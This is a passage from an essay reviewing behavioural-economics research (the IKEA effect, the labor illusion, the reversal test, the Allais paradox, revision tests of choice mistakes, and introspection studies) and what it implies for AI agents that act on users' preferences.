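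Effort alone was not enough to produce the premium. In a Lego experiment with 118 people, each person bid on their own set and on a partner's:

| What people did with their set | Bid for own set | Bid for partner's set |
|---|---|---|
| Received it already built | $0.32 | $0.26 |
| Built it | $0.84 | $0.42 |
| Built it and took it apart | $0.43 | $0.29 |

Only the gap in the middle row was statistically significant. In a final experiment, 39 people assembled storage boxes, but the researchers stopped some of them two steps before the end. Those who finished bid $1.46, while those who were stopped bid $0.59, even though the latter had all the parts and could easily have finished at home. People who finished bid more whether or not they considered themselves do-it-yourself types.

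An agent that takes over the last steps of a task might therefore remove most of what the user would have valued. Leaving those steps to the user might preserve that value, but nobody in Norton and colleagues' study finished a box that someone else had started, so the study did not test this.

Later work supports the effect, though probably at a smaller size. Sarstedt, Neubert and Barth (2017), in *The IKEA Effect. A Conceptual Replication*, found it again and traced it to a feeling of ownership. Marsh, Gil and Kanngiesser, in *The Influence of Collaboration and Culture on the IKEA Effect*, tested 128 children aged five and six in Britain and India, who paid for toys with up to 10 coins. After building a foam monster, the children valued it about one coin more than before, and they valued an identical monster they had not built about a quarter of a coin less. Neither building with another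 child nor the child's country made a clear difference.

*When labor leads to persuasion* (Pelled, 2023) combined 45 comparisons of how much people valued a product. It found a moderate average effect of 0.57 standard deviations, which fell to 0.38 after a correction for weak results that researchers had probably left unpublished. The effect was largest (0.75) for physical objects that people assembled without customizing. For digital products without customization it was 0.29, with a confidence interval that included zero. Much of what AI agents take over is digital, so these results may apply more to a robot that assembles furniture than to an agent that fills in a form.

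Ownership may account for part of the effect. *Owning leads to valuing* (Białek, Gao and colleagues, 2023) found that people value things more when they own them, by an average of about 0.57 standard deviations across 26 samples. But ownership cannot easily explain the Lego results. People who received a ready-made set bid only 6 cents more for it than for their partner's. Those who took their set apart bid less than those who kept it whole, even though they had handled it for longer.

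### Why one attachment counts as meaning and the other as a bias

The difference in name comes largely from how the researchers measured the attachment. Norton and colleagues compared each bid with one for an identical box or with a stranger's offer, so any excess looked like an error. De Bellis and colleagues asked people how meaningful they found manual work, a question with no correct answer. If they had instead valued an hour of vacuuming at the local cleaner's wage, they could have reported that people "overvalue" doing it themselves.

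A stranger's offer is a poor standard for what something should be worth to its maker. A student may reasonably pay 30 cents more to keep a box than she would for an identical one, because she built it. She would be mistaken, though, to expect strangers to pay extra too. The 14 students who folded cranes apparently made this mistake about other people's bids, and it could explain part of what they bid themselves.

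Norton and colleagues give an example with more money at stake. A homeowner has laid a brick walkway by hand and thinks it has raised the value of his house, but buyers see a badly laid walkway. An agent helping him sell should tell him what buyers are likely to pay, because he presumably wants the house to sell. If he is staying, the agent has no reason to replace the walkway with a better one.

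The cause of an attachment doesn't settle whether it is a preference or a bias. One explanation of the IKEA effect is *effort justification*, in which people come to like what they worked for because otherwise their effort would feel wasted. The meaning people find in housework could have the same origin. But people acquire many of their tastes in ways they did not choose, and an agent that ignored every taste with an unflattering origin would have few left to act on.

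### A website that showed its work

The walkway suggests a test that doesn't depend on the name. An agent can look for a false belief behind a preference, correct the belief and see what remains of the preference. A study of waiting shows where this test would be useful.

For *The Labor Illusion* (2011), Buell and Norton built an imitation travel website and had 266 people search for the same trip. Some got their results at once. Others waited between 10 and 60 seconds, watching either a progress bar alone or one with a changing list of the sites the program was "searching" and the fares it had "found". Everyone received the same results. On a seven-point scale, people who saw the list valued the service at 5.36, and those who saw only the bar valued it at 4.96. Longer waits generally lowered the ratings.

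In another experiment, 118 people ran the same search on two competing flight websites, one of which gave results instantly. When the slower site showed its work, 62% preferred it after a 30-second wait and 63% after a 60-second wait. When it showed only a progress bar, the figures were 42% and 23%. Both sites returned the same flights, so people could see that waiting had gained them nothing on that occasion.

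They may still have believed that the slower site was more thorough and would do better next time. *Worth the Wait?* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) describes a later experiment in Buell and Norton's series that points to this kind of mistake. People valued the service more when it displayed its searching, but the number of sites it actually searched made no difference.

Neither of the two experiments included people who knew that the researchers had staged the delay. Adding such a group would turn the study into an *accurate-information test*, which has three steps:

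1. Find a factual belief on which the preference might rest.
2. Tell the person the truth about it, without adding which option is better.
3. Let them choose again, and compare them with similar people who were told nothing.

If the preference disappears, it probably rested on the false belief, but that belief doesn't explain a preference that survives. The extra line about the robot vacuum fails the second step because it praises one option in addition to giving people information about it.

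### Waiting for an AI answer

AI chatbots now provide a much larger version of the experiment, since most display an answer word by word as they write it. Chen and colleagues studied compar:IA, a French government website where visitors put a question to two unnamed AI models and vote for the better answer. When a model had already answered the same question, the site randomly showed either a new answer as the model wrote it or a stored answer from that model almost instantly.

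Visitors preferred answers they had watched unfold on the screen. Among votes that picked a winner, showing a stored answer all at once lowered its chance of winning by 25.8 percentage points. New and stored answers can differ, so the researchers also compared 265 texts that had appeared both ways. These texts won 57% of such votes when they unfolded and 29% when they appeared all at once. Visitors more often described the instant versions as superficial, incomplete or incorrect.

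Those descriptions can't all be right, because the words were the same. At least some visitors were mistaken about accuracy, and an accurate-information test should remove that mistake. But Chen and colleagues point out that text may also be easier to follow when it unfolds at a readable pace. The votes don't show whether visitors preferred slower text for this reason or because they believed a slower answer took more work. It would help to tell half the visitors that an instant answer is a stored copy of one the model wrote earlier in the normal way. If they still preferred text that unfolds, it would probably be because they like reading that way.

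Answers slowed by heavy traffic did not win noticeably more often, and each doubling of the wait made visitors 1.3 percentage points less likely to ask another question. By contrast, the laboratory study *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (2026) used one model for all the answers and found that participants took a delay as a sign that it was deliberating, although very long waits risked looking inefficient. The researchers suspect that people will read less into delays as they get used to faster systems. If so, experience would serve the same purpose as the accurate-information test.

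The same test could apply to all the attachments to effort so far:

| Preference | False belief that might support it | What might survive the correction |
|---|---|---|
| Vacuuming by hand | A robot cleans badly | Satisfaction in doing the work |
| Keeping a box one has built | Anybody would pay that much for it | Attachment to one's own work |
| A travel site that shows its search | It finds better fares | Enjoyment of watching fares come in |
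| An AI answer that unfolds on screen | An instant answer is less accurate | Easier reading |

The Swiss survey suggests three beliefs that an agent could check when the chore is vacuuming. People who found manual tasks meaningful were more likely to think that users do the job at least as well as the machine, that autonomous products cost too much and that they are complicated to use. They were also more likely to say that the machines take over fun tasks, which no fact about the robot would refute.

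A preference can pass the test and still be unsound. A smoker who knows all the risks may keep smoking and still wish to quit. Failing the test can also mislead, because information may do more than correct a belief. Someone who learns that a website staged its delay may reject the site for deceiving them, even if they would gladly have watched an honest display for 30 seconds. An experimenter could check this by offering them a third site with a display labeled as entertainment only.

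The test also does not help with a preference that involves no false belief. A man may know exactly how well a robot cleans and what it costs, and still choose to do the vacuuming himself only because he always has.

### The reversal test

*Status quo bias* is a tendency to prefer an option because it is how things already are. In *The Reversal Test* (2006), the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord cite an experiment in which students received either a mug or a chocolate bar for filling in a questionnaire. When offered a swap, about nine in ten kept what they had. The experimenters had chosen the gifts, so it is very unlikely that so many students in each group happened to receive the one they liked better.

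Bostrom and Ord were writing about proposals to raise human intelligence. Many people think this would have bad consequences overall, but hardly any of them think lowering intelligence would be good. They must therefore believe that the present level is about the best possible, or at least that any small change would make things worse. That would be a remarkable coincidence unless something explains it. Under the *reversal test*, anyone who objects to both raising and lowering a quantity must explain why the present amount is right. If they can't, there is reason to suspect status quo bias.

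The test can be tried on a man who vacuums for an hour every Saturday and has turned down a robot. The quantity is the time he spends cleaning floors:

1. Ask whether less would be worse. He has refused the robot, so apparently he thinks it would.
2. Ask whether more would be better. He could swap the vacuum cleaner for a broom and take two hours, but he doesn't want that either.
3. Ask why one hour is right.

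He may have a good answer, such as that an hour clears his head and a second hour would hurt his back. That answer would be more convincing if he had chosen to clean for an hour. If the size of his flat determined the time, we can ask what he would do in a flat half the size. Someone who needs an hour of housework to clear his head would look for another chore, while someone who was only used to cleaning his floor would probably stop after 30 minutes.

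Bostrom and Ord accept that a person can have good reasons for keeping things as they are. One is *transition costs*, the one-time expense and effort of making a change. A user who buys a robot vacuum has to pay for it, learn to use it, and keep cables off the floor. These are reasons not to buy it, but they don't affect whether life would be better with it. The agent can set them aside by asking whether the user would use the robot if somebody else had already paid for it and set it up.

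### Would someone who has a robot ask for the chore back?

It may be more revealing to look at people who already own a robot vacuum. They can easily go back to doing the chore themselves by leaving the robot on its dock and taking out the old vacuum cleaner. If they often did this, their attachment to the chore could hardly be status quo bias, because using the robot is now their status quo. If they almost never did, the Saturday cleaner would have reason to question whether he would miss the chore.

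De Bellis and colleagues provide a little evidence by comparing more than 8,000 owners of an autonomous cooking machine with the Swiss survey sample. The owners found manual tasks less meaningful, averaging 4.29 against 4.69, a difference of 0.285 standard deviations. Because the researchers measured the owners only once, we can't tell whether people who cared little about cooking bought the machine or whether owning it made cooking matter less to them.

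Researchers could run a cleaner experiment by lending a robot for six months to a random half of a group of people who had refused one. Everyone would then choose between a robot and its value in cash. If the borrowers mostly kept their robots and the others mostly took the cash, status quo bias would be a likely cause, because chance had decided who had a robot. But the borrowers would also have learned what living with a robot is like. To separate learning from bias, the researchers could take the robots away for a few weeks before offering the choice.

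Bostrom and Ord's *double reversal test* uses an outside change. In their example, a chemical in the water supply is about to damage everyone's brain slightly, and a safe treatment would permanently raise intelligence by just enough to compensate. Most people would accept the treatment. Years later the chemical starts to disappear, so intelligence will rise above its original level unless somebody undoes the treatment. Few people would want to undo it, so they are content with the higher level. This suggests that the treatment would have been a good idea even without the chemical.

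For the Saturday cleaner, the outside change could be a dog. Its hair doubles his vacuuming to two hours a week, so he buys a robot that does half of it, and he is back to his usual hour. A year later his daughter moves out and takes the dog, and the robot can now do all the vacuuming. If he keeps it running, he has a strong reason to think he would have been better off with one before the dog arrived. If he switches it off and goes back to his old vacuum cleaner, he wants to do the chore himself.

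### Objections to the test

People often settle into a routine by trial and error, which may be why the amount they do now suits them. Bostrom and Ord allow for this when they ask for an explanation. Trial and error is a more plausible explanation for a household chore than for human intelligence, because the Saturday cleaner has had years to try cleaning more or less often and can see the results himself.

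Some changes also have no obvious opposite. Replacing manual work with a robot changes who does the job as well as how long it takes, so "I clean the floor with a broom" is not really the reverse of "a robot cleans the floor". The man may reject the broom because it cleans less well, and we can't infer from that how much he likes the work.

Bostrom and Ord use the double reversal test to separate a real judgement from a preference for the status quo, but that preference can also affect the test's result. By the time the dog leaves, the robot is part of the status quo, so the man may keep it for the same poor reason he once refused it. It would be better to test him when doing nothing isn't an option. If the robot broke down the week the dog left, and the shop offered him either a free replacement or its price in cash, he would have to decide whether he wanted a robot.

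Even a free choice to keep the robot may not show what he wants, because convenience can tempt him. He might press the button every Saturday while wishing he still did the vacuuming himself, much as the smoker lights another cigarette. He may also have gotten used to the robot. De Bellis and colleagues wonder whether people who now accept kitchen appliances and cruise control just adapted to them and found meaning elsewhere, but say they can't answer this. If he has adapted, he no longer misses the chore, but that alone doesn't show that he is better off without it.

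Some philosophers deny that favouring the status quo is always a bias. Jacob Nebel argues in *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value* (2015) that it can be rational to favour valuable things because they already exist. Someone who refuses to trade his grandfather's watch for a slightly better one does not seem confused. A weekly routine that a man has kept for 30 years might deserve similar loyalty, though this is harder to believe if he has never liked it.

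The most awkward objection to an agent using the reversal test is that the test counts it against people if they can't say why the present arrangement is best. That may be fair in a debate about public policy, where people ought to give reasons. But the school-supplies shopper could not have explained what browsing gave her until an agent had taken it away. An agent that demanded reasons would respect the preferences of articulate users and dismiss the same preferences in everyone else. Offering the Saturday cleaner the replacement or the cash avoids this problem, because he can show his preference by choosing.

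## Asking people whether their own choices were mistakes

If the Saturday cleaner takes the cash instead of a new robot, somebody still has to decide whether his choice was a mistake. Economists have tried leaving that decision to the person who chose. They show people two of their own choices that conflict and ask whether they want to change either one. The method grew out of a dispute about gambles that began in Paris in 1952.

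### The Allais paradox

At a conference that year, the French economist Maurice Allais put some hypothetical gambles to Leonard Savage, an American statistician who was developing expected utility theory. Savage gave a version of them in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), using a lottery with 100 tickets:

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
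| Gamble 2 | $0 | $2,500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 3 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $0 |
| Gamble 4 | $0 | $2,500,000 | $0 |

Many people choose Gamble 1 over Gamble 2 because it makes them rich for certain. Many of the same people choose Gamble 4 over Gamble 3, because a 10% chance of winning feels much like an 11% chance and Gamble 4's prize is five times as large. Savage made the same choices.

Expected utility theory does not allow this pair of choices. Let u stand for how much a sum of money is worth to the person. Someone who prefers Gamble 1 to Gamble 2 must have

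u($500,000) > 0.01 × u($0) + 0.10 × u($2,500,000) + 0.89 × u($500,000)

and subtracting 0.89 × u($500,000) from both sides leaves

0.11 × u($500,000) > 0.01 × u($0) + 0.10 × u($2,500,000)

Preferring Gamble 4 to Gamble 3 leads to the same line with the sign reversed, so no values of u fit both choices.

Within each pair in the table, tickets 12 to 100 pay the same whichever gamble the person takes, so it seems they should not affect the choice. On the other 11 tickets, Gamble 1 is identical to Gamble 3 and Gamble 2 to Gamble 4. Savage called this reasoning the *sure-thing principle*. After working through it, he kept Gamble 1 but switched from Gamble 4 to Gamble 3, and wrote that in doing so "I have corrected an error".

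Allais thought the original choices were reasonable. Someone who draws ticket 1 in Gamble 2 has given up a fortune they could have had for certain, whereas in Gamble 4 they would probably have won nothing anyway. A ticket-by-ticket comparison leaves out this difference, which matters to someone who judges each gamble as a whole.

An agent managing someone's savings would have to take a side in this dispute. Even if it sided with Savage, it could not tell from the inconsistency alone which choice to correct, since Savage could also have become consistent by keeping Gamble 4 and switching to Gamble 2.

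In 1974 the psychologists Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky tested whether other people would follow Savage once they understood his reasoning. Participants chose between gambles of this kind, read an argument against their choice, and chose again. Those who had violated the sure-thing principle read an argument for it, and those who had followed it read Allais's argument. Few people changed their choices, and violations remained common.

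The experiment had only 29 participants, and none of them could win anything. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (Herweg, Hippel and colleagues, 2024) describes a larger replication with real payments. In it, a systematic Allais pattern appeared only after people had read the arguments, which should not have happened if reflection simply removed errors.

### Choosing rules, then breaking them

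Someone who changes their mind after hearing an economist's argument may just be deferring to the economist. Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, tried to avoid this by first asking people which rules they wanted to follow, then showing them where their choices broke those rules. The main experiment had 110 participants, mostly undergraduates at Ohio State University.

In the first stage, participants looked at 18 rules for choosing between lotteries, with coloured circles standing for the lotteries. For each rule, they decided whether to let it choose for them or to choose themselves, and the decision could affect their pay. For example, if someone selected transitivity and later chose lottery A over B and B over C, the rule would choose A over C for them. Someone who had not selected it would make that last choice themselves. Selecting a rule therefore meant delegating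 a choice, much like giving an agent a standing instruction.

Six of the rules were standard ones from decision theory:

- **Fewer options:** if you choose A from A, B and C, also choose A when only A and B are available.
- **Better odds:** choose the lottery that gives at least as good a chance of beating any given amount.
- **Transitivity:** if you choose A over B and B over C, choose A over C.
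- **Independence:** if you choose A over B, keep that choice when both are mixed in the same proportion with a third lottery.
- **Branch independence:** if two lotteries share a part, keep your choice when a different shared part replaces it.
- **Consistency:** if you choose A over B once, always do so.

Savage's argument about tickets 12 to 100 is a case of branch independence. In the earlier example, the choice between $30 and $45 reversed when both probabilities shrank, which violates independence.

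Another six rules were the opposites of these. The opposite of transitivity, for instance, chooses C over A for someone who chose A over B and B over C. The last six were meaningless and made it harder to notice that the others were opposites. If people selected rules to please the experimenters or to save effort, they should have selected the opposites too. About 85% selected each standard rule, but only about 10% selected each opposite.

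In the second stage, participants answered 33 lottery questions that the researchers had picked to provoke rule violations. Participants were no more likely to follow a rule if they wanted to follow it. They broke rules they had selected 30% of the time and rules they had not selected 24% of the time, a difference that chance could explain.

The third stage was the *revision test*. A screen showed, side by side, a rule the participant had selected and the lottery choices that broke it, with a neutral explanation that following the rule would have led to different choices. Participants could change their lottery choices, drop the rule, do both or do nothing. The table shows what they did.

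| Rule | Selected the rule | Selected its opposite | Changed lottery choices to fit | Dropped the rule | Left the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer options | 83% | 12% | 78% | 2% | 19% |
| Better odds | 90% | 9% | 29% | 21% | 49% |
| Transitivity | 83% | 11% | 66% | 5% | 17% |
| Independence | 83% | 14% | 34% | 16% | 47% |
| Branch independence | 82% | 15% | 55% | 0% | 41% |
| Consistency | 85% | 5% | 79% | 0% | 13% |

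People changed their lottery choices to fit the rule in 47% of the 468 conflicts and dropped the rule in 13%. Nielsen and Rehbeck count the original lottery choices as mistakes in the first case and the choice of rule as the mistake in the second. When people resolved a conflict in one of these two ways, they sided with the rule 79% of the time. When the rule was one of the opposites, they sided with it 36% of the time.

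This reading makes a fairly modest normative assumption, that the revised decision is the one that counts because the person had more information when making it. It also leaves open how to interpret the 37% of conflicts that people left alone. Tiredness may explain many of those. In a version of the experiment where people faced more conflicts, they left 33% alone at the first opportunity to revise and 65% at the last. If a user ignores an agent's question, the agent should therefore not treat that as endorsement.

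A follow-up study with 500 people online, which tested only independence, gives more reason for caution. People who had broken the rule changed their lottery choices to fit it in 31% of conflicts, and people who had selected the opposite rule changed their choices to fit that one at the same rate. These revisions look no different from deference to whichever rule is on the screen.

The study also tested participants' reflective thinking. People with below-average scores were about twice as likely to change their lottery choices as to drop the rule (36% against 17%), while people with above-average scores did each about equally often (27% and 30%). If careful thought favoured independence, people with higher scores should have been more likely to keep it.

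### How many of the rules pass the test

Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, got the same figures from the original data but objected to the way the analysis pooled them. People who broke many rules counted many times over. The better-odds rule also had four chances to produce a conflict, while branch independence had one. They instead calculated a rate for each person and rule:

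reconciliation rate = (violations before − violations after) / violations before

Here, "after" means after the person had a chance to change their lottery choices. Bayle and colleagues then compared the rate for each rule with the rate for its opposite. The overall difference remained, but among individual rules, only the fewer-options rule and transitivity showed a significant difference. With the original method, the difference for branch independence was also significant.

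Failing the test is not always evidence against a rule. People changed their lottery choices to fit the consistency rule in 79% of conflicts, more often than for any other rule. The consistency rule still failed because so few people had selected its opposite that the comparison rested on seven conflicts. The doubt about independence is more serious, because the online study had hundreds of conflicts and there was still no difference.

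Bayle and colleagues also ran a new online experiment with 451 people in the United States. They tested only the fewer-options rule, because enough people had selected both it and its opposite in the original study to make a comparison practical. The main result held up, but the effect was much smaller than in the original laboratory data. People who had selected the rule and broken it corrected an average of 21% of their violations by changing lottery choices, compared with 7% for the opposite rule. In the laboratory data, the figures were 71% and 17%.

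In the first stage of the new experiment, 78% of people selected the rule and 51% selected its opposite, so at least 29% selected both. They can't have fully understood what they were delegating. An agent that hurriedly collected standing instructions from users might easily end up with similar contradictions.

Bayle and colleagues suggest two reasons why people correct violations of some rules and not others. One is that some rules are harder to apply. Better odds, independence and branch independence all involve mixtures of lotteries, and people may not see that they have broken such a rule even after being told on screen. The other is that people who keep violating independence are rejecting it. An agent should explain the rule better if people misunderstand it and stop bringing it up if they reject it. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by having people apply the rule to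 a new example before revising their choices. Anyone who applied it correctly but kept their original choices would probably be rejecting the rule.

### A study that found mostly deliberate violations

Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion from a similar experiment with 237 people in Bonn. They suspected that the Ohio design had made sensible rules look too attractive by placing them among absurd ones, stating them in simple wording that made them more persuasive, and giving no hint of why anyone might want to break them.

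They therefore left out the opposites and called the rules "choice assistants". They also used lotteries that people might have a reason to choose "wrongly". In this example a computer draws a number from 1 to 100:

| | 1–18 | 19–38 | 39–80 | 81–100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery A | €0 | €30 | €9 | €0 |
| Lottery B | €9 | €9 | €0 | €30 |

Both lotteries give a 20% chance of €30. Lottery A also gives a 42% chance of €9, and lottery B a 38% chance, so the better-odds rule chooses A. But someone who takes A and draws number 90 gets nothing, and knows that B would have paid €30. In a 1992 experiment with smaller prizes, 42% of 90 people chose the equivalent of B. On average B pays 36 cents less than A, which is not an absurd price for avoiding the worst regret.

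Participants in Bonn again selected rules, chose lotteries and revised their decisions. This time everyone reviewed all their choices under a rule together, whether or not they had broken it. The study tested four rules, and consistency now meant treating two lotteries with the same odds alike. Selection rates were 83% for better odds, 68% for transitivity, 54% for consistency and 40% for branch independence.

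Herweg and colleagues called a violation a mistake if the person ended up both wanting the rule and following it, and intentional if the person still broke the rule at the end and did not want it. They classified 948 cases, four rules for each of 237 people. In 59% of cases the person never broke the rule, and in about 16% the behaviour was hard to interpret. The remaining 25% were clearly either mistakes or intentional violations, and nearly 70% of those were intentional. The intentional share was 91% for branch independence, the rule behind Savage's change of mind, but only 45% for better odds.

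To check whether drawing attention to regret had caused this result, the researchers showed the same lotteries to another 112 people in the plain format of the Ohio study. Nobody broke the better-odds rule this time, because the better lottery was easy to spot. For the other three rules, 71% to 87% of the clear violations were still intentional, so the display does not explain why the two studies disagree.

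### The same behaviour, two verdicts

Much of the disagreement comes from what each study counts:

| What a participant does | Verdict in the Ohio study | Verdict in the Bonn study |
|---|---|---|
| Selects a rule, breaks it, then changes the lottery choices to fit | Mistaken lottery choice | Mistake |
| Selects a rule, breaks it, then drops the rule | Mistaken choice of rule | Intentional violation |
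| Selects a rule, breaks it and changes nothing | Unresolved conflict | Unclear |
| Never selects the rule, breaks it and changes nothing | Not counted | Intentional violation |

The people in the last row matter most. When Herweg and colleagues left out everyone who had not selected a rule at the start, the intentional share fell by about 30 percentage points for every rule. It fell from 73% to 43% for transitivity and from 45% to 13% for better odds. Only branch independence still had more intentional violations than mistakes, and chance could explain that difference.

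People who turned down a rule, broke it, and stood by the result may still agree with the rule, because in both experiments turning it down also meant keeping a decision for oneself. Nielsen and Rehbeck point out that someone may agree with a rule and expect to follow it unaided, and that people generally dislike having choices made for them. Such a person might break transitivity by accident and be too tired to fix it at the end of a 90-minute session. The Bonn study would then record an intentional violation, although the person had rejected only delegation. There is still a good argument for including these people, since they look like the clearest possible examples of people who reject the rule.

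Both studies use a single question to measure whether people agree with a rule and whether they want something else to apply it for them. It would be better to ask about these separately, since a user may think it foolish to buy on impulse and still not want an agent to enforce a rule against it.

Neither study's percentages apply to everyday decisions, because both sets of researchers chose lotteries in which people were likely to break the rules. We can fairly conclude that people consider some of their violations mistakes but not others, and that the proportions vary greatly from rule to rule. An agent therefore can't assume that every inconsistency it finds is an error to correct.

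### Discarding only the choices people misunderstood

Welfare economists, who study whether policies leave people better off, need to know which choices to trust as evidence of what people want. Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed trusting every choice except those made under a demonstrable misunderstanding. One of their examples is an American visitor to Britain who looks left before stepping into the road, although the traffic is coming from the right. Nobody would infer that the visitor wants to be run over. The visitor has misperceived the situation, so the choice isn't evidence of what they want.

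The choices that remain form the *welfare-relevant domain*. Within it, option x ranks above option y only if the person never chooses y when x is available. If someone picks x in some circumstances and y in others, with no evidence of misunderstanding in either, the framework does not rank the two.

Applied to Savage's choices, this framework surprisingly ranks neither Gamble 3 nor Gamble 4 above the other. He took Gamble 4 at first and Gamble 3 after studying the table, and he knew the prizes and the odds both times, so there is no obvious choice to discard. Gamble 1 still ranks above Gamble 2 because he chose it both times. His statement that he had made an error matters only if it is evidence that he had misunderstood the gambles. An agent following the framework would have no grounds for switching him to Gamble 3 or for objecting if he switched himself.

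Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Decisions Improvable?*, examine how well evidence of misunderstanding identifies bad choices. They call a choice *improvable*, rather than a mistake, if a planner with the same information, full knowledge of the person's aims and a perfect ability to find the best option would choose differently. Someone who compares only three flights because comparing 300 would take all evening has not made a mistake, since the time saved is worth more than the money lost. The choice is still improvable, because an agent could compare all 300. But an agent falls short of this planner whenever a preference is tacit, because it then lacks full knowledge of the person's aims.

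Bernheim and colleagues divide a decision into understanding the options, judging which outcomes are better, and finding the best option. They doubt that anyone can prove a person's judgement of the outcomes wrong. Researchers can show that a man who drinks a lot of sugary soda underestimates the health risk or has never considered it, but both are failures of understanding. If he knows all the consequences and still thinks the soda is worth it, no further fact will prove him wrong.

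In their main experiment, some participants filled in a table of the chances and payments in each lottery before choosing. They got 11% of these tables wrong. Participants made Allais-type choices, picking the safer lottery more often when it paid for certain than when the researchers had scaled down the odds of both lotteries. The gap was 15 percentage points when people had filled in the tables correctly and 8 points when they had not. If misunderstanding produced these choices, the gap should have been larger when the tables were wrong.

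This supports Allais, but only as far as the tables can detect errors. In other tasks there was no risk and one option paid more, so the researchers knew when somebody had chosen badly. A substantial share of these bad choices came from people who had filled in their tables correctly. A correct table therefore doesn't prove that a choice was good, and someone who fills one in incorrectly may still pick the right option by luck.

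Bernheim and colleagues also tested an easier method, asking people how confident they are in a choice. Low confidence was a poor sign of error. People often said they lacked confidence because they did not know whether the lottery would pay out, or because they liked both options about equally. An agent that asked "Are you sure?" and overrode everyone who hesitated would often override people who did not think they had made a mistake.

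They consider false alarms worse than missed errors when the goal is to overrule someone's choice. The same should hold for an agent that acts without asking. More false alarms are acceptable if the agent only points out possible errors, at least until the user stops reading its messages.

### Whether there is an error-free chooser to find

Talk of correcting mistakes suggests that people have true preferences which their errors distort. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) argues that psychology gives no reason to think a perfectly rational chooser exists inside each person. According to the paper, much of behavioural welfare economics imagines such a chooser, surrounded by a psychological shell that interferes with what the chooser wants, and economists try to work out what the chooser would do without the shell.

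Their argument uses a cafeteria where customers tend to take whichever food is displayed more prominently. A customer might take cake when the cake is in front and fruit when the fruit is in front. Even if he had perfect information, unlimited attention and complete self-control, cake may still appeal to him more when he sees it first. He would have made no error of reasoning, and there may be no fact about which food he "really" prefers.

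Armstrong and Mindermann proved that a person's reward function cannot be inferred from their behaviour. Infante and colleagues raise a more fundamental problem, because they doubt that people always have a stable one.

If they are right, Savage may have formed a preference for Gamble 3 when he studied the table, because he wanted his choices to fit a principle, rather than uncovered one he already had. The replication in which people began to show the Allais pattern after reading arguments gives some support to this reading, as do the conflicts that people left unresolved, at least those that tiredness does not explain. Nielsen and Rehbeck mention a view that a general rule and a particular preference will naturally clash now and then, and that a person need not give up either.

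The objection has less force against Bernheim and Rangel's own proposal. We don't need to imagine an inner chooser to see that the visitor to Britain did not want to step in front of a bus, because the visitor acted on a false picture of the road. The objection is also weaker against a revision test than against an economist who calculates what people would choose without their biases, because in the revision test the actual person makes the final decision. But it undermines the claim that the final decision shows what the person wanted all along. An agent that talks a user into more consistent choices may have changed the user's preferences instead of discovering them.

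### What an agent could borrow

The revision test would suit many instructions people give agents. Suppose the traveller from Melbourne tells an agent that they would pay $40 to avoid an hour of waiting in an airport. A month later they choose a ticket that saves $60 but adds five hours of waiting. By their own rule, avoiding those hours was worth $200. The agent could show them the rule and the ticket side by side, explain that the other flight was better under the rule, and let them change either one.

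If the user switches flights, the original choice was probably a mistake. If they keep the original flight because they have a friend in the layover city, the agent has learned about a tacit preference and can add an exception to the rule. If they do nothing, the agent has learned very little, and it should book what they chose.

The experiments suggest that the agent should make the two answers equally easy to give, with neither as the default. It should also check whether the user is just deferring to it. It could occasionally show a choice that already fits the rule and offer the same chance to change it, as the Bonn study did. If a user revises those choices just as readily, their other revisions are weak evidence of mistakes. People seem to tire quickly of being shown their inconsistencies, so the agent should save the test for choices that are expensive or that the user will make again.

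People must also be able to apply the rule themselves. Nearly everyone can see what "$40 an hour" implies about a flight, but far fewer can see what independence implies about their pension. If they accept the agent's correction without understanding it, the agent has in effect made the decision for them.

How a choice feels is much harder to test in this way. The school-supplies shopper might agree to the rule "buy only what is on the list" because it sounds sensible. If the agent then showed her that the neon pencils broke the rule, she might well delete them, because the screen would show a reasonable rule and an unnecessary purchase. The agent would record a corrected mistake, but the comparison would have left out the pleasure of coming across the pencils. The Bonn researchers could put regret into a table of prizes because regret depends on sums of money that people can see, but nothing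 comparable exists for the pleasure of browsing.

She could try to write a rule for it, such as "leave me something to discover". But the agent could not tell from her cart whether she had broken that rule, and putting the feeling into words might change what she said she wanted. A direct trial would be fairer. She could do the shopping herself one year, leave it to the agent the next, and then say which she would rather repeat.

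## What changes when people put their preferences into words

Some psychologists have found that explaining a preference can change it, and that people may then choose something they are less happy with later. An agent that tries to find a user's tacit preferences by asking what they like and why may therefore change those preferences.

Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993), in *Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction*, showed five posters to each of 43 women studying at the University of Virginia. Two were paintings by Monet and Van Gogh. The other three were humorous: a cartoon of animals in a hot-air balloon and two captioned photographs of cats. About half the women, picked at random, wrote down why they liked or disliked each poster. The experimenter told them this was only to organize their thoughts, and threw the pages away. The other women wrote about their studies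 and career plans. Everyone then rated the posters from 1 to 9.

| Poster | Wrote about studies and career | Wrote reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Monet | 7.48 | 6.59 |
| Van Gogh | 6.62 | 5.50 |
| Animals in a balloon | 3.88 | 6.17 |
| Cat, "Gimme a Break" | 4.00 | 5.39 |
| Cat, "One Step at a Time" | 3.76 | 4.83 |

The experimenter then surprised the women by letting each of them take a poster home. The posters stood in bins, rolled up with only their blank sides showing, and she left the room while they chose. Of the 21 women who had not written reasons, 20 (95%) took a painting, compared with 14 of the 22 who had (64%).

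About 25 days later, another experimenter phoned the women without knowing which of them had written reasons. The caller asked each woman whether she still had the poster, had hung it up and planned to keep it, how much she liked it, and what she would sell it for. Wilson and colleagues combined the answers into a satisfaction score with an average of zero. The women who had written reasons averaged −0.26 and the others 0.26.

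### Why giving reasons might mislead

People often know that they like a painting without knowing exactly why. Wilson and colleagues argue that when people have to give reasons, they give ones that come to mind easily and sound plausible, for example that a Monet haystack is a boring subject. People then adopt the opinion those reasons support and choose a poster based on it. Once the poster is on the wall, they stop thinking about reasons, go back to judging pictures as they usually do, and like the poster less.

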